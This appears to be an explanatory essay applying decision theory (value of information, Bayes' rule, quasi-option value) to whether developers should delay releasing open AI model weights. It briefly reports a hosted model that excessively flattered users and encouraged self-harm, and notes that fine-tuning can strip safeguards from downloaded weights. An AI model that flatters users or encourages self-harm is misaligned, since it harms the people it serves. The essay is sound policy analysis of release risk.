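# When Is It Worth Delaying the Release of AI Model Weights to Learn More?

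## The choice between releasing weights now and waiting

A large AI model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. According to the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the weights encode what the model has learned. The files can be large. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

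A developer can offer hosted access, keeping the model's weights on its own servers and letting people send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can then see inputs and outputs, block users who break the rules, and shut off access entirely. Alternatively, the developer can release the model with open weights, which anyone can download, copy, modify and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. The weights matter most for the release decision because they are enough to run and alter the model.

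The developer of a finished model therefore has to decide when to release the weights as well as whether to. It can publish them at once, or it can make a more limited release first, watch for a few weeks or months, and then decide. A limited release and the wait that follows it make up a stage. A stage may produce evidence that full release would be dangerous, or that it would be fine, but in the meantime everyone who would have used the weights goes without them. The developer has to judge when the evidence a further stage may produce is worth the delay.

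### What a download gives away

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing. NTIA gives the benign example of adding text in a language missing from the original training data. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and whoever removes them can share the altered model. Some developers have tried fine-tuning meant to resist this kind of tampering. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo it.

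People who download the weights can also run the model wherever they like. For a hospital or a bank, much of the appeal is that confidential data never reaches the developer. But the developer also can no longer see what anyone does with the model or cut off their access.

A developer cannot take back weights once it has released them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back online, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users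 excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

AISI points out that, short of a recall, halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and releasing a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where NTIA observes that a legal takedown request is more likely to work than it is against a file on someone's laptop. But slowing the spread does not affect the copies people already hold.

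Unlike a release, a decision to withhold weights can be reversed later. Economists call the extra worth of keeping such a choice open its option value. Hosted access can also be switched off and later restored. In response to a US government order, Anthropic switched off two hosted models for every customer on 12 June 2026, the day the order arrived (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

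All of this assumes that the weights stay private until the developer releases them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman (2023) uses this case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* to argue that staged release needs protection against leaks. A developer can also reverse a decision to withhold weights, but it cannot undo the delay.

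### Smaller models first, or hosted access first

In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing a weaker version of a model before the full one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, using what it learned from the smaller versions to guide how it handled the larger ones.

The meaning of the phrase has since changed. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, gives three examples of staging: limiting API access to vetted users, gradually widening access based on monitoring, and not making the parameters downloadable "initially". Under this usage, a company can stage a release even if it never intends to publish any weights. So when a developer reports that it released a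 model in stages, it helps to check what it released at each stage.

Releasing a smaller model's weights first and offering hosted access to the full model yield different evidence. Releasing the smaller model shows what people do without supervision, including after they remove the safeguards. But that model is weaker, so it won't reveal any dangerous ability that appears only at the larger size, and each release of weights is irreversible. Hosted access lets people use the very model whose release is in question, and the developer can end it at any time. However, the filters and monitoring are still in place, so a few months of hosted use without incident are only limited evidence of what would happen without them.

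Hosted fine-tuning, in which users train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers, narrows that gap. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, which has published open-weight models and sells a hosted fine-tuning service, places this option between ordinary API access and publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a rehearsal for open release will usually not want to restrict what data people bring, because restrictions would hide the misuse the developer is trying to observe.

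They also discuss less conventional options between releasing the weights and withholding them. A developer could split a model so that some of its layers run on the user's machine and the rest on a server, or lock it to particular hardware. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the layers kept on the server, and nobody yet understands well how the difficulty of doing so grows with the model's size. Hardware locking looks useful in niche cases at best.

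It is not clear how many developers of open models stage their releases. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no staged deployment in any of them. Some developers may have staged a release without reporting it, but the absence across all ten families is notable because official guidance recommends the practice.

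### What each course of action risks

At any decision point the developer can release now, withhold, or run another stage.

Releasing now delivers the benefits immediately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several: private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire, and safety research that requires access to the weights. The risk is that the developer discovers a harm too late to stop it. The size of that risk depends heavily on what people can already download. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models after testing them in-house, giving four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests. It reports that even those versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered. If that finding is right, holding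 the models back would have achieved little.

While a developer withholds weights, people go without the benefits of release, and capable models stay in the hands of a few well-resourced companies. Solaiman lists avoiding such concentration among the most prominent arguments for wider access. Withholding also may not prevent harm, because a determined actor may find another model of roughly the same capability. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Earlier in the year, AISI tested only cyber skills and found a lag of four to seven months.

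Adding another stage keeps both of the other options open but delays full release. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a doctor at Imperial College London who got the full GPT-2 model to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours, work that could have happened sooner if the model had been released earlier. The same report notes that outside researchers find it harder to evaluate a model properly before its full release. A stage can therefore hold up some of the evidence the developer is waiting for. The weights can also leak during a stage, and the developer may learn little from it. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Open models lag withheld frontier models by 93 days, so the longer studies would outlast a withheld model's lead.

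### Probability of harm, expected value and discounting

A developer can't know in advance whether releasing a model's weights will do serious harm, but it can estimate the probability. The relevant harm is what NTIA calls marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that from closed models, other technologies and the open models already in circulation. NTIA cautions that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. The estimate will rest partly on judgement. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that even with a perfect forecast of what future models can do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

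Expected value combines probabilities with stakes. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) works through a small case, in which a planner chooses between a message about safety and a message about efficacy. With probability 0.6 conditions favour the safety message, which then gains 12 points against 6 for the other. With probability 0.4 they favour efficacy, and the safety message gains 4 points against 9. The expected values are

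safety: 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8

efficacy: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

and a planner who has to choose blind should choose safety. A planner who could find out the conditions first would switch to efficacy whenever they favoured it, and would average 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8. The two extra points come entirely from the cases where the news changes the choice. If the safety message had been better under both conditions, finding out would have been worth nothing.

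A stage seldom settles the matter as neatly as that. More often it makes harm look somewhat more or less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that out of 100 models like the one in question, 20 would do serious harm if published and 80 would not. Suppose also that a stage turns up warning signs for 12 of the 20 harmful models and, by false alarm, for 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Twenty models then show warning signs, and 12 of those are harmful:

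P(harmful, given signs) = P(signs, given harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(signs) = 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6

A developer who sees the signs should raise its estimate that the model is harmful from 20% to 60%. A developer who sees none should lower it only to 10%, because 8 of the 80 models that show no signs are harmful. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two estimates average to the original 20%, so nobody can count on a stage to be reassuring. A stage can still separate riskier models from safer ones, but that doesn't help a developer who would publish the weights at both 60% and 10%.

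Waiting also delays the benefits of release, and discounting values a benefit less the later it arrives. At 10% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in twelve months is worth 100 ÷ 1.1, or about 91, today. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release policies, applies such a discount rate and also subtracts a one-time penalty from open-weight policies because they are irrevocable. The economic model does not derive the value of a catastrophe, so its user has to supply one. An ordinary interest rate probably understates what an AI developer loses by waiting, since the best open-weight model in June may be unremarkable by December.

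### Waiting to learn and waiting to prepare

Developers say they release models in stages to learn about them and to allow time to prepare for their effects, and they often give both reasons at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* describes OpenAI's aim in 2019 as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. What the developer learns from testing might change the release decision, while preparation and adaptation change the conditions into which the model is released.

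Delaying release can give a developer time to learn and give others time to adapt. If the developer is certain to publish eventually, whatever it learns during the stage, that learning is worth nothing to its release decision because it cannot change the decision. The delay could still be worth a good deal as adaptation time if hospitals and software companies spent it patching their systems. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as adaptation time for people who defend computer networks.

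One stage can serve both purposes, and Thinking Machines presents its own stages as a way to gather evidence and build resilience. But the two purposes call for different users. A developer who wants to learn how people will misuse a model needs a broad and fairly unruly set of users, while one who wants to give defenders a head start needs to admit them and keep attackers out.

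## Calculating what a stage is worth

The running example is a hypothetical developer that has finished a model and must either publish its weights or withhold them. If the model is harmless, publishing is worth 100 points. If it is dangerous, publishing is worth −400 points, which is the good it does minus the harm it adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Withholding is worth 0 in both cases. The developer estimates a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

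Publishing at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50

and since 50 beats 0, a developer with no way of learning more should publish. That would change if danger were likely enough. Writing p for the probability of danger, the two choices tie when 100 × (1 − p) = 400 × p, which gives

p = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20%

This is the decision threshold. The developer should publish below 20% and withhold above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of damage to benefit, so the points can stand for dollars or for something harder to count. If the damage were 900 instead of 400, the threshold would fall to 10%, and publishing and withholding would have equal expected value for this developer.

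### What certainty would be worth

Before asking what a real stage is worth, it helps to ask what the developer would give to know the truth. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, define this quantity by imagining an ideal experiment that reveals the true state of the world. Let a be the action (publish or withhold), θ the true state (harmless or dangerous), u the value of the outcome, and E the average over the developer's probabilities. Then

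value of perfect information = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

In the first term the developer learns the state before picking the best action, while in the second it has to pick one action for all states. A developer who knew the state would publish the model if it were harmless and withhold it if it were dangerous, for an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Acting without that knowledge yields an average of 50, so perfect information is worth 40.

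All 40 points come from the news that the model is dangerous, which saves 400 points and has a 10% chance of arriving.

No real stage can be worth more than perfect information. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, emphasized this bound in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who sells the answer, and compared the clairvoyant's role in decisions to that of the ideal Carnot engine in thermodynamics, a benchmark for practical devices. The bound is useful because the developer can calculate it without estimating how well the stage works. In the running example, releasing now is worth 50 points, and releasing after waiting for certainty is worth 90 points before subtracting any loss from the delay. If the wait destroys more than 40 ÷ 90, or 44%, of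 the release's value, then no stage of that length is worthwhile, however good its evidence.

Howard also showed that the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Similarly, suppose a developer is unsure whether a harmless release is worth 60 points or 140, with even chances. Publishing has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14 in the first case and 86 in the second. The developer publishes either way, so learning which figure is right is worth nothing to this decision, even though the two differ by more than a factor of two. Learning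 whether the release is dangerous is worth 40, even though a 10% chance of danger looks like a smaller uncertainty.

### A stage that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the developer can run a stage of hosted access before deciding. The stage might raise an alarm, for example if monitoring catches users getting real help with cyberattacks. The chance of an alarm is 50% if the model is dangerous and 5% if it is harmless.

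In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous. The stage raises an alarm for 50 of the dangerous models and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Since 50 of the 95 alarms are correct, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 53%. This is well over the threshold, so the developer should withhold the weights. Of the 905 models for which the stage raises no alarm, 50 are dangerous, or 5.5%, so without an alarm the developer should publish the weights.

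Raiffa and Schlaifer call this kind of working preposterior analysis. For every result the experiment might give, one finds the best action in light of that result, and then averages over the results. Writing z for the result,

value of a stage = E over z of [max over a of E(u(a, θ) given z)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

A developer who follows the stage publishes 855 harmless models and 50 dangerous ones out of every 1,000. The expected value is

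0.855 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 65.5

which is 15.5 more than publishing now. Of the 100 harmless-release points at stake, the false alarms forfeit 4.5 on average, while the correct alarms avoid 20 points of damage. So a stage that misses half of all dangerous models still captures almost two-fifths of what certainty would be worth.

Raiffa and Schlaifer then subtract the cost of the experiment to get its net gain. For a stage, the main cost is the delay loss, the share of the release's expected value that disappears during the wait. If the delay loss is d, the stage is worth running when

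65.5 × (1 − d) > 50, that is, when d < 15.5 ÷ 65.5 = 23.7%

The 23.7% limit applies if the harms and benefits shrink together, as they might if better models overtook this one for every purpose. If waiting reduced the benefits but the damage from a dangerous release stayed at 400, then 85.5 × (1 − d) − 20 would have to exceed 50, so the wait would be worthwhile only if less than 18.1% of the benefits were lost. A developer should therefore check which kind of loss it faces before using 23.7% as its limit.

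### When no result would change the decision

A worse stage might still raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless models but catch only 10% of dangerous ones, perhaps because the people who would misuse the model stay away while the developer is watching. Out of 1,000 models, it would raise 10 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm would lift the probability of danger to 10 ÷ 55, or 18%. That gives the developer good reason to be more worried, but it is below the threshold, so publishing is still the better choice. Since the developer would also publish if there were no alarm, the stage is worth nothing, and any delay makes it a loss.

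In this example, withholding the weights after an alarm would leave the developer half a point worse off than if it had never run the stage. Withholding would avoid 0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 4 points of damage but forfeit 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points of benefit. If withholding at 18% still seems right to a cautious developer, it probably thinks the damage is worse than 400 points and should redo the calculation with a higher number.

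Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove the equivalent result for companies that pay people to rate an AI agent already in use. If the company has already fixed its repair schedule and no finding can change it, the evaluation has a gross value of zero and a net value of minus its cost. The same result applies to a developer that is already certain to publish.

The general condition is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A 10% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

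odds after an alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm if the model is dangerous divided by the chance of an alarm if it is harmless. An alarm changes the mind of a developer who was going to publish only if it carries the odds past the threshold, so the requirement is

likelihood ratio > threshold odds ÷ prior odds = 0.25 ÷ 0.111 = 2.25

The first stage has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, well above the required 2.25. The worse stage has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, which is slightly too low. With a 5% false alarm rate, a stage has to catch more than 11.25% of dangerous models to be worth anything to this developer.

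A stage can be worth running even if it catches few dangerous models, as long as harmless models seldom set off its alarm. A stage that caught the same 10% but raised false alarms for only 1% of harmless models would also have a ratio of 10, and would be worth 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 points. Weak evidence can also add up. Two independent stages that each have a ratio of 2 are worth nothing alone, but if both raise an alarm the combined ratio is 4, so running both is worth slightly more than nothing before subtracting the loss from repeating the delay.

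A real stage usually ends with some number of abuse reports of varying seriousness rather than a plain yes or no, so somebody has to decide how much counts as an alarm. By the same condition, the developer should withhold after any result with a likelihood ratio above 2.25. Suppose the original stage can also turn up weaker signs, which appear for 20% of dangerous models and for another 5% of harmless ones, giving a ratio of 4. Withholding after weak signs as well as strong ones would raise the stage's value from 15.5 to 19, and a developer that waited for overwhelming proof would forgo those 3.5 points. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained in 1961 that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe". The standard of proof should depend on the stakes, and here the developer should withhold on evidence that reviewers at a scientific journal might well find unconvincing.

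### A developer inclined to withhold

If the prior chance of danger is above 20%, the developer's default is to withhold. An alarm can't change that. The stage now earns its value only when it raises no alarm and this is reassuring enough to permit a release. The condition is the mirror image of the earlier one:

chance of no alarm if dangerous ÷ chance of no alarm if harmless < threshold odds ÷ prior odds

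If a developer puts the chance of danger at 30%, the odds are 0.429 and the right-hand side is 0.25 ÷ 0.429 = 0.583. For the original stage, the left-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 0.95 = 0.526, which is just low enough to pass. A quiet stage lowers the probability of danger to 18%, and the stage is worth 6.5 points. At a prior of 40%, the right-hand side falls to 0.375, which is below the left-hand side, so the stage is worth nothing.

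Unlike the developer who was going to publish, this one gains little from eliminating false alarms. If the prior probability of danger is 30%, even a stage with no false alarms would have to catch more than 42% of dangerous models before the absence of an alarm could justify a release. This developer needs a test that dangerous models rarely get past, and it can tolerate quite a few false alarms.

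One such test is HonestCyberEval, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It is an example in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which considers what evaluations the European Union can reasonably demand of AI companies, given that EU law requires the burden to be in proportion to the purpose. The testers show the model the segments of code where they planted the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real targets, but success is only a weak sign of danger, since real attackers get no such hints.

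Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass a screening test like this, and that a pass counts as an alarm. The alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. This is below the 2.25 needed to change the decision of the developer who starts with a 10% probability of danger, so the test is worth nothing to that developer. For the developer who starts at 30%, a model that fails the test has only a 4% probability of being dangerous, and the test is worth 29 points, more than four times as much as the hosted stage.

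| Prior chance of danger | Best choice without evidence | Perfect information | Hosted stage | Screening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | publish | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | publish | 40 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 20% | either | 80 | 36 | 36 |
| 30% | withhold | 70 | 6.5 | 29 |
| 40% | withhold | 60 | 0 | 22 |

Every column peaks at the threshold, where the developer is closest to indifferent and a little evidence can change its decision. The tie at 36 is a coincidence. At a prior of 1%, even the hosted stage is useless, because an alarm would raise the probability of danger only to 9%, which is too low to change the decision. Two developers who disagree about the prior can therefore disagree about whether to run a stage, even if they agree on how well it works.

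Tests can't always be ranked by how informative they are. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first everything achievable with the second, whatever the decision and the stakes. For tests with two results and two possible states of the world, Blackwell found that the more informative test is the one whose results, starting from even odds, move the probability at least as far in both directions.

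The hosted stage moves a 50% probability of danger up to 91% or down to 34%. A version that caught only 40% of dangerous models, with the same false alarm rate, would move it to 89% or 39%. Both shifts are smaller, so nobody should prefer this version, all else being equal. The screening test moves the probability to 66% or 9%. It raises the probability less than the hosted stage does but lowers it more, so neither test is better in general. According to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), when there are only two states, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses.

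Mougan and colleagues want regulators to compare evaluations by informational value, but conclude that no single metric will do. To judge whether an evaluation is informative enough to require, they propose asking whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific to the risk and rigorous. These are good criteria, but a test could meet all four and still be unable to change what the developer or the regulator does. For a release decision, the first thing to check should be whether the test could change what they do.

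### Evidence that helps with something else

One might object that this calculation is too narrow, because a stage that can't change this release may still help the developer learn how to build the next model, or persuade the public that the company is careful. On this view, a stage can be useful even if its calculated value is zero.

Evidence can be informative without being useful for a particular choice. The statistician D. V. Lindley proposed a measure of the information in an experiment, derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for cases where the aim is knowledge of the world and no decision is pending. A measure of this kind is the expected fall in uncertainty, in Shannon's units. By this measure, at a prior of 10%, the screening test in the running example yields about two-thirds as much information as the hosted stage. But the screening test is worth nothing to the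 release decision, while the hosted stage is worth 15.5 points. Howard thought this gap made Shannon's measure unsuitable for decisions, because it depends only on probabilities. He pointed out that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same information.

The better reply to the objection is to accept it and add more actions to the calculation, since the formula covers any action put into it. If an alarm would lead the developer to redesign a later model, the calculation should count the value of that redesign toward the stage. Howard thought the method applied as much to founding a research laboratory as to testing light bulbs. Zhang and Esposito describe a company that will make a repair whatever it finds, but has the staff to fix only one of two faults. Knowing which fault is worse is then worth the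 difference between them. A developer certain to publish might likewise use a stage to decide which safeguard to work on first.

Even with these other uses counted, a stage is worth running only if its value exceeds the value lost to the delay. Suppose the developer runs the worse stage, which catches 10% of dangerous models, and a second model is coming with the same stakes and a 15% prior chance of danger. Suppose also, generously, that an alarm about the first model is equally good evidence about the second. An alarm would then raise the second model's chance of danger to 26%, which is over the threshold, so the developer would withhold it. The stage is now worth 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 points. If the delay loses 5% of the first release's value, or 2.5 points, the stage still isn't worth running.

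The evidence will carry over less well than that, because the second model will differ from the first. Evidence becomes outdated even for a single system in continuous use. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that, after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability grows as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. They warn that this figure is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts.

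Evidence counts in favour of delay only if the developer would lose it by publishing now, as it would lose what the logs of hosted use reveal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends analysis before deployment to inform the decision to deploy, and monitoring after deployment to guide the next generation of systems. It also recommends that developers estimate the safety gap before building a model. This gap is the difference in dangerous abilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them, and the framework cites evidence that it widens as models get larger. Measuring the gap on the current model could therefore affect how large a model the developer builds next. But the developer can strip the safeguards from its own copy and take those measurements as easily after publishing as before, so they are not a reason to delay.

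Public trust comes from people seeing the developer run the stage, whatever the stage finds, so the calculation can include it as a separate payoff. Its size depends on whether people believe the stage could have stopped the release. The worse stage couldn't have, and 5.5% of the time the developer would publish the weights just after its own monitoring had raised an alarm. It would then have to justify the release on the grounds that 18% is less than 20%, which might lose it more trust than skipping the stage would have.

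## Why an irreversible release can justify waiting

A developer that could recall published weights would have little reason to hold them back. Suppose the hosted stage in the running example has a delay loss of 10%, and the benefits and harms of a release both build up steadily over time. If recall were possible, the developer could publish today, watch for the same alarm, and withdraw the weights if it came. It would get the first 10% of the release's value whether or not the alarm came, which is 5 points on average. It would get the rest only if there was no alarm, which adds 0.9 × 65.5 = 58.95. The total is 63.95, which is more than the 58.95 it would get by running the stage first.

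OpenAI was in roughly that position with its GPT-4o update, which it withdrew. Because a developer of open weights can't withdraw them after release, it has to compare the 58.95 points from waiting with the 50 from publishing now, and it should wait.

### Developing land that nobody can restore

Economists first worked out this reasoning for forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society deciding whether to develop land it can't restore, when it may later learn what the land was worth untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved what is called the irreversibility effect, which is that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they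 aren't risk-averse.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods. In the first period a planner either develops a whole tract of land or preserves it. Development is final, but a planner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period. Write B₁ for first-period benefits and B₂ for second-period benefits, with a 1 in brackets for developed land and a 0 for preserved land. The second-period benefits also depend on something unknown, θ, such as whether a plant growing there turns out to be useful. Developing at once is worth

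B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

whether or not the planner will learn θ, because nothing remains to be decided. Preserving the land is worth

without learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

with learning: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The second of these is at least as large as the first, because picking the best action for each θ does at least as well on average as picking one action for all of them. So the prospect of learning raises the value of preserving the land but doesn't change the value of developing it. A planner who ignores that prospect will sometimes develop too soon but, in this model, never too late. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between the two lines quasi-option value.

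In the running example, publishing takes the place of development. With a 10% delay loss, publishing now is worth 50, publishing after an uninformative wait is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, and following the results of the hosted stage is worth 58.95. A developer who forgets that the stage will produce evidence compares 50 with 45 and publishes now, but the correct comparison is 50 with 58.95, which favors waiting. The quasi-option value is 58.95 − 45 = 13.95.

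The option to learn before releasing also replaces the single 20% threshold with two. If p is the probability of danger, publishing at once is worth 100 − 500p and running the stage is worth 0.9 × (95 − 295p). Publishing at once is better only when p is below 6.2%. Between 6.2% and 32%, the developer should run the stage. Above 32%, it should withhold the weights without running the stage, since even a stage that found no sign of danger would not justify a release. A developer who puts p at 15% would publish if the only choice were now or never, but should wait if the stage is available.

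Fisher and Hanemann also use a partly hypothetical case to show how large the effect might be. A wild relative of corn grows on a mountainside in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders might use it to produce corn that grows back each year without replanting, but only if nobody develops the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preservation brings any such benefit. The expected future benefits are $3.11 billion a year for development, about four times the $0.76 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value is still $0.33 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the breeders' research would develop the land if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by any amount.

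Their proof assumes that the planner learns just as much whether or not development goes ahead. This is reasonable for wild land, because people discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. It is a stronger assumption for an AI model, because some evidence may come only from wide use.

### Option value is not an extra benefit

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The calculation of a stage's worth already includes this value, so adding a premium for irreversibility would count it twice. The hosted stage was worth 15.5 points before any loss from delay. Waiting reduces that by 10%, which gives the quasi-option value of 13.95 points.

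That mistake could change the decision. Suppose the delay loss is 30%. Following the stage is then worth 0.7 × 65.5 = 45.85, and publishing now is worth 50, so the developer should publish now. If the developer also added the quasi-option value of 0.7 × 15.5 = 10.85, it would get 56.7 and wrongly conclude that it should wait.

In this example the quasi-option value is positive even though waiting is a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann explain that this can happen because quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, which measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait in the first period. They contrast it with the gain from being able to learn when the planner makes the best first-period choice both with and without that ability. At a 10% delay loss that gain is 58.95 − 50 = 8.95, and at 30% it is zero, because the developer publishes either way. So a company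 may be right that holding back weights has option value, but it still has to show that the option is worth more than the loss from delay.

The case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish their concept of option value from an older concept of the same name, which does depend on attitudes to risk.

### Only possible bad news makes waiting worthwhile

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, used the same reasoning to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for when to commit to an irreversible project. The investor should go ahead if and only if

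cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × expected size of the mistake

In the running example, the hosted stage raises an alarm 9.5% of the time. Publishing a model that has set off the alarm loses 163 points on average, so the stage is worth 9.5% of 163, or 15.5 points, the same value as before. Delaying loses 10% of 65.5, or 6.55 points, which is less than the stage is worth, so the developer should wait.

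The right-hand side doesn't include good news, which is why economists call this the bad-news principle. Suppose the stage might reveal that the model is excellent at finding new drugs, making its release worth ten times as much as anyone thought. A developer who publishes today would get that benefit anyway, and sooner, so the possibility is a reason not to delay.

It also follows that a high expected value is not a reason against waiting. If every payoff in the running example were 20 times larger, publishing now would be worth 1,000 points. The developer should still wait if the delay loss is 10%, because the mistake it might discover would also be 20 times larger. But the developer should immediately publish a release worth only 5 points if there is no prospect of news that could make anyone regret it.

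For waiting to help, the information also has to arrive in time. Bernanke points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of an investment if nobody will reduce it soon. The possibility of a harm that takes five years to show up lowers the expected value of publishing a model, and may be a good reason to withhold it. But it doesn't justify a three-month stage, which would end before anyone could detect the harm.

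Bernanke's rule determines whether to publish now, which is a slightly different question from whether a stage is worth running. For the developer who starts with a 30% probability of danger, publishing now is worth −50 and following the stage is worth 6.5, before any delay loss, so waiting beats publishing by 56.5. But the developer could get 50 of those points by withholding the weights and learning nothing, so the stage itself adds only 6.5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, accordingly treats Bernanke's measure and the Arrow and Fisher measure as separate concepts. The two measures are equal for a developer inclined to publish but differ for one inclined to withhold.

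### How far benefits must exceed costs

A two-period model allows only one chance to learn, but for most projects new information keeps arriving, and someone who has waited a month can always wait another. McDonald and Siegel (1982) solve this version of the problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. One of their examples is a canal through the Everglades, the wetlands of southern Florida. Building it would cost a fixed amount F, including the lost value of the park. The benefits are worth V, which moves up and down at random in small percentage steps (geometric Brownian motion). The government picks a trigger value C and builds the canal when V first reaches it.

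A higher trigger brings a larger gain, C − F, but the gain comes later and may never come. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar payable when V first reaches C is worth (V ÷ C)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1. The right to build the canal is therefore worth

(C − F) × (V ÷ C)^β

and the trigger that makes this as large as possible is

C = F × β ÷ (β − 1)

So the government should build only when benefits exceed costs by the factor β ÷ (β − 1). To find β one needs the discount rate r, the volatility σ of the benefits, and the payout rate δ, which is the share of the project's value that its owner gives up each year by not having built it. In the notation of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, β is the positive solution of

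½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Suppose the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20% a year. The middle term is then zero, leaving 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β(β − 1) = 2 and β = 2. The required ratio is 2 ÷ (2 − 1) = 2, so if the canal costs $1 billion, the government should wait until its benefits reach $2 billion.

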